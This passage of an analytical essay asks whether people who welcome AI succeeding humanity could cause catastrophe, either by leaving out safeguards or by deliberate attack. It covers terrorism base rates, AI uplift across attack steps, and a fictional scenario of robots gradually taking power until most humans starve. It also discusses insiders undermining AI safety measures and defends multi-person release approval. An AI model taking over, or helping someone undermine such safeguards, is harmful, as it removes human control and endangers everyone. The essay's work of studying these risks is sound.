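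Relatives can be a poor choice of contact. The first people to die at Tumbler Ridge were the shooter's mother and brother, and the Brazilian farmer allegedly planned to kill his own son. A company or a friend needs to consider who the target might be before telling a relative.

People need not work through the responses in the table in order. The message about the conference centre on Mill Street mentions a place, a day and preparations, so whoever receives it should call the police at once rather than begin with a gentle private question. The man who cannot sleep needs someone to ask him that night whether he is thinking of suicide. If his sister then mentions the gun and the manager he blames, she should call the police too. Anyone who disagrees with the philosopher's essay can reply to it, but it calls for no other response.

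## Can supporters do harm without ever attacking anyone?

People who would never hurt anyone themselves can still contribute to a disaster by building, funding or releasing a dangerous AI system, or by failing to restrain it. The peaceful record of successionists therefore does little to reassure their critics. A separate worry is the very few people who would kill everyone if they could. Hardly any of them can do much damage today, but better technology could make even a handful of them dangerous.

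### Harm through ordinary work

The critics' case depends more on who holds the belief than on how many do. Slashdot reproduces a passage in which Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, says the believers are few but "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". Torres reports that Lanier had earlier told Vox he meets many people in AI who think it would be good to wipe out humanity. Both remarks could be true, since Lanier works in technology and would meet more of these people than most of us do.

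A small influence on AI could do more harm than an attack. Suppose a decision at an AI company raises the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, that amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, many times the toll of the worst attack by a lone gunman. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and nobody could measure so small a change or trace it to the person who made the decision.

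Successionist beliefs bear most directly on whether to restrain AI. Many people build or fund AI without any views about humanity's successor, but someone who thinks it wrong to hold AIs back has a moral reason to leave safeguards out. A successionist might do harm without malice, by releasing an AI they mistakenly believed was wise and kind. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, argues that far more people could cause a global catastrophe by mistake than would cause one on purpose.

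Some people whom critics call pro-extinctionist don't have this reason to drop safeguards. Torres explains that technologists who themselves hope to become posthuman want a superintelligence that will help them merge with machines. They therefore need one that does what they ask, though they might still neglect everyone else's interests.

When Jacobin asked Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, about the views of Larry Page and Richard Sutton, he said that they were "playing dice with humanity's future" and that "this should be criminalized". Asked what he would outlaw, he talked about efforts to build AI, so he was not proposing to punish an opinion.

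### Gradual, consensual, or only a debate?

Successionists reply that they do not want a massacre. Daniel Faggella says he wants a successor that "you would gladly prefer" to see in charge, according to an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. He also discussed "succession scenarios to avoid" in a January 2026 interview, according to an outline in NonZero Newsletter (2026).

Michael Druggan, an engineer who lost his job at Elon Musk's company xAI in July 2025, defended the movement in similar terms. In a post that TechIssuesToday reproduces, he wrote that nobody in it is "anti-human" and that "We don't want bad things to happen to humans for no reason". The phrase "for no reason" doesn't rule out wanting bad things to happen for a reason, though it would be unfair to conclude much from the wording of one post.

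If Faggella is sincere in this reply, he has grounds to oppose a violent takeover or a careless launch. But "you" might gladly prefer the machine while your neighbour does not. Successionists do not seem to have proposed a way to ask eight billion people for their consent, or said what would happen to those who refused.

A gradual handover could also end badly. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story that begins with robots that people like and trust. Some countries give them legal rights, then let them hold office. Robots take over most jobs and come to outnumber human voters. Solar panels replace farmland because machines don't eat, and most of the remaining humans starve. No one in the story wanted this, and people had welcomed many of the early steps. The story is fiction, but it shows why agreeing to each step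 is different from agreeing to the result.

Others say they only want a debate. That is a good defence for a philosopher with no role in AI, and for Faggella, a market researcher who does not build the systems he discusses. It is weaker for an engineer or investor who could act on the conclusion, though they too may keep their philosophy separate from their work.

### Do these beliefs change what people do at work?

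Nobody seems to have shown that successionist beliefs have changed a decision at an AI company. The best evidence that they might comes from Jasmine Sun, a journalist who interviews AI researchers off the record. She told Qureshi (2026), in *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, that one influential person worried about a future in which "the monkeys [humans] are still running the show". Another said he cared much more about what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than about what would happen to humans next year.

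Sun does not think such views are common in the companies. These two remarks show indifference to human control more clearly than they show support for extinction. Part of her worry is that governments will find it harder to agree on safety rules if influential people cannot agree that humans should stay in charge.

She also argues that a few people's convictions can shape the technology, because so few can build it. Dario Amodei's objections to mass surveillance and to selling to authoritarian governments became Anthropic policy. Sun also traces the internet's open, borderless design to the beliefs of a few people at Stanford and the American defence research agency DARPA. These cases make it plausible that a successionist in charge of a company would run it differently, but neither involves a successionist.

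Most AI researchers have other reasons for what they do. In Sun's interviews, some expected cures for every disease, some thought superintelligence was coming whatever they did, and some wanted a financial stake before AI took everybody's jobs. The engineer who told Teslo that he saw no alternative to handing over control still builds AI, though he also said his greatest fear was that "we might all die". People who dread extinction and people who would accept it do the same work, so it is hard to tell from the work which view someone holds.

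*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that engineers already building AI may adopt successionism to relieve the strain of making something they fear. If so, the belief did not lead them to start the work, but it might still make them less likely to resign or to object when a safety test goes badly.

Researchers could find out by asking employees confidentially about their views and then following what they do. They would need to compare people with the same job, pay and information, and look at decisions where safety conflicts with something else, such as whether to vote to delay a launch after a failed test, report a problem or ask for more time. If successionists approved risky launches more often, that would be good evidence, especially if researchers had recorded their views beforehand. It would be even stronger evidence if someone gave up money or prestige to loosen a safeguard,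 because ambition and greed could not explain it.

Lanier told Vox that some AI workers don't want a "bio baby" because having one might attach them to the biological world. If he is right, support for human extinction by AI can affect a decision as important as whether to have a child. But one person's account of other people's reasons is weak evidence, and deciding not to have a child harms nobody.

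Honest answers would also be hard to get in such a study. Druggan said he left xAI because of his posts about AI philosophy. His colleagues, and successionists elsewhere, may have concluded that keeping quiet is safer.

### A willing person and a usable tool

The second argument is about deliberate killing. Torres uses "agent-tool coupling" to mean that a disaster needs both someone willing to cause it and a technology that makes it possible.

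Few people would want human extinction, because they would have to accept their own death as well as everyone else's. According to Torres, this excludes political terrorists, nearly all governments, and even suicide bombers who die for the sake of a group. In 2016 Torres could find no notable group that had wanted both its own death and everyone else's. Torres was more worried about individuals with private grievances, who are probably the most numerous potential attackers.

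Because the world is so large, even an extremely rare wish has some adherents. If one person in 10 million is willing, there are about 800 such people among eight billion. The number who are both willing and able then depends on how many people have the means:

expected number = population × P(willing) × P(able | willing)

The last term is the chance that a willing person is able. Suppose for now that it is the same as for anybody else.

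| Share of people able to act | Expected number willing and able | Chance that there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0008 | 0.08% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.008 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 1 in 100 | 8 | over 99.9% |

The number of willing people is 800 in every row, but the chance that at least one of them has the means rises from less than one in a thousand to more than a half as the share of people able to act rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. A low rate of violence today therefore does not guarantee safety later, even if nobody becomes more hostile. All these inputs are guesses. If only one person in a billion were willing, every expected number would be a hundred times smaller.

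Willing people are probably less likely than others to be able. Dangerous skills usually take years of study, steady work and the trust of colleagues, which are hard for someone in despair or consumed by hatred. People who have built a career also have more to lose. If willing people were only a tenth as likely as others to be able, the expected number in the fourth row would fall from 0.8 to 0.08.

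People willing to cause a catastrophe could instead be more likely than others to be able to do so. Someone who badly wants to cause one may learn whatever it requires, and some radical movements attract capable people. Research that Torres cites found that well-educated, technically literate men were the largest group among members of the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental movement. If willing people were ten times as likely as others to be able, the expected number would be 8.

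Historically, the first effect seems to have been stronger, since the attackers who wanted everyone dead were mostly young men with crude weapons. But it protects us only while skills are hard to acquire. If an AI supplied them, a desperate 20-year-old might be almost as capable as a trained specialist. The share of people able to act would rise, and those willing to act would lose much of their disadvantage in skill. With the figures above, the expected number would rise from 0.00008 to 0.8, a ten-thousandfold increase instead of a thousandfold one.

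### A scenario of individuals who want everyone dead

Critch and Tsimerman sort all possible AI-driven omnicides by who meant to kill: states, institutions, individuals, the AI itself or nobody. They count a case as intentional even if the killers meant to kill only some people and nearly everyone died.

In the story about individuals, AI companies sell realistic simulations of the world, and some customers use them to act out atrocities. People compete to shock each other, and talk of destroying humanity spreads, partly because people can tell anyone who objects that it is a joke. More people then come to sincerely want extinction. Some want justice for genocides or for harm to nature. Others want a fresh start in which AI replaces flawed humans, an end to human suffering, or the feeling of power that would come from killing everyone. Small groups rehearse in the simulations until their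 plan works, then carry it out.

The first three motives are found among misanthropes, successionists and philosophical pessimists, so the story describes real beliefs, but it does not show that they are likely to lead to omnicide. Critch and Tsimerman present their stories as possibilities to avoid, not as predictions, and give no probabilities. They offer no evidence that acting out atrocities in a simulation makes people want real ones. Their only historical example of a group that called for extinction is the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which rejects violence.

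The rehearsals matter most in the story because they remove the usual obstacle of incompetence. But the story leaves out what police and public health agencies would do with the same technology. They could rehearse too, and they would have more money and could work openly.

### What terrorism can tell us

Instead of guessing about willingness, one can start from data on terrorism. An analysis posted on an online forum about existential risk used the Global Terrorism Database to calculate average attack rates for 2010 to 2019. It found about one attack a year for every 700,000 people worldwide, and one for every 3 million in a group of mostly Western countries.

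The worldwide rate implies about 11,000 terrorist attacks a year among eight billion people. Most kill nobody, and very few attackers want everyone dead. If even one attack in 1,000 came from someone who did, there would be about 11 such attacks a year. There are only a handful of known cases over half a century, although nobody has checked the motives behind every attack.

The same analysis found about 60 attacks a year per million Northern Irish nationalists, but fewer than 0.1 per million British or American environmentalists. Among Muslims in Britain and the United States who told pollsters that suicide bombing is sometimes justified, the rate was in the low tens per million. So even in a group defined by its approval of violence, there was at most about one attack a year for every few tens of thousands of members. An estimate for supporters of extinction could therefore vary several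 hundredfold depending on which group they are compared with.

A deeper problem is that the rate of terrorism sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of people who would use a much more powerful tool. Someone who would end the world if it were easy may see no point in planting a bomb, and so would never appear in the database. Nearly everyone who does appear there had an aim other than ending the world.

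### Rare skill and better defences

Lack of competence is a strong reason to doubt that supporters could destroy humanity themselves. In 2023 the terrorism researchers Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman reviewed the literature and found no terrorist group with both the wish to destroy humanity and the ability to do it directly. One difficulty, which Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson described in a 2020 model of biological risk, is that an attacker has to succeed at a series of steps, and a single failure is enough to stop them. Sandberg and Nelson concluded that powerful, well-resourced actors were a greater danger than isolated individuals, even though there are far fewer such actors.

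If a plan has ten steps and the attacker has an even chance at each, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If a tool raises the chance at each step to 90 percent, it succeeds about once in three. Modest help at every step can therefore turn a hopeless plan into a serious one, which makes AI assistance more worrying than if it helped with only one step.

Defences improve too. Governments have invested heavily in preventing attacks with weapons of mass destruction, and some high-security laboratories screen their staff. Society can also become better at surviving attacks that aren't prevented. If defenders improve as fast as attackers, the share of people able to cause a catastrophe may not grow. But defences have to work every time, and defences against a new technology may arrive only after it has spread.

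Kallenborn and Ackerman also describe spoilers, groups that could never destroy the world but might be able to spoil an effort to save it, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid. An employee of an AI company who wanted machines to take over could be a spoiler by undermining a safety measure, which is much easier than building a superintelligence. There seems to be no known case of this.

Companies can protect themselves against a spoiler, and against colleagues who merely care too little, by requiring several people to approve a release. They don't need to ask anyone about their philosophy. If one employee in 1,000 would approve a release they knew to be disastrous, leaving the decision to a single person carries a one in 1,000 chance of approval. If at least three of five people must agree, and they decide independently, the chance falls to about one in 100 million. Even if one employee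 in 20 would approve, the panel's chance of doing so would be only about one in 860.

The five may not be independent, though. If a founder chose them from one circle of friends who admire the same ideas, requiring three signatures might be little safer than requiring one. Including people from outside that circle would help, as would letting any one of the five halt a release.
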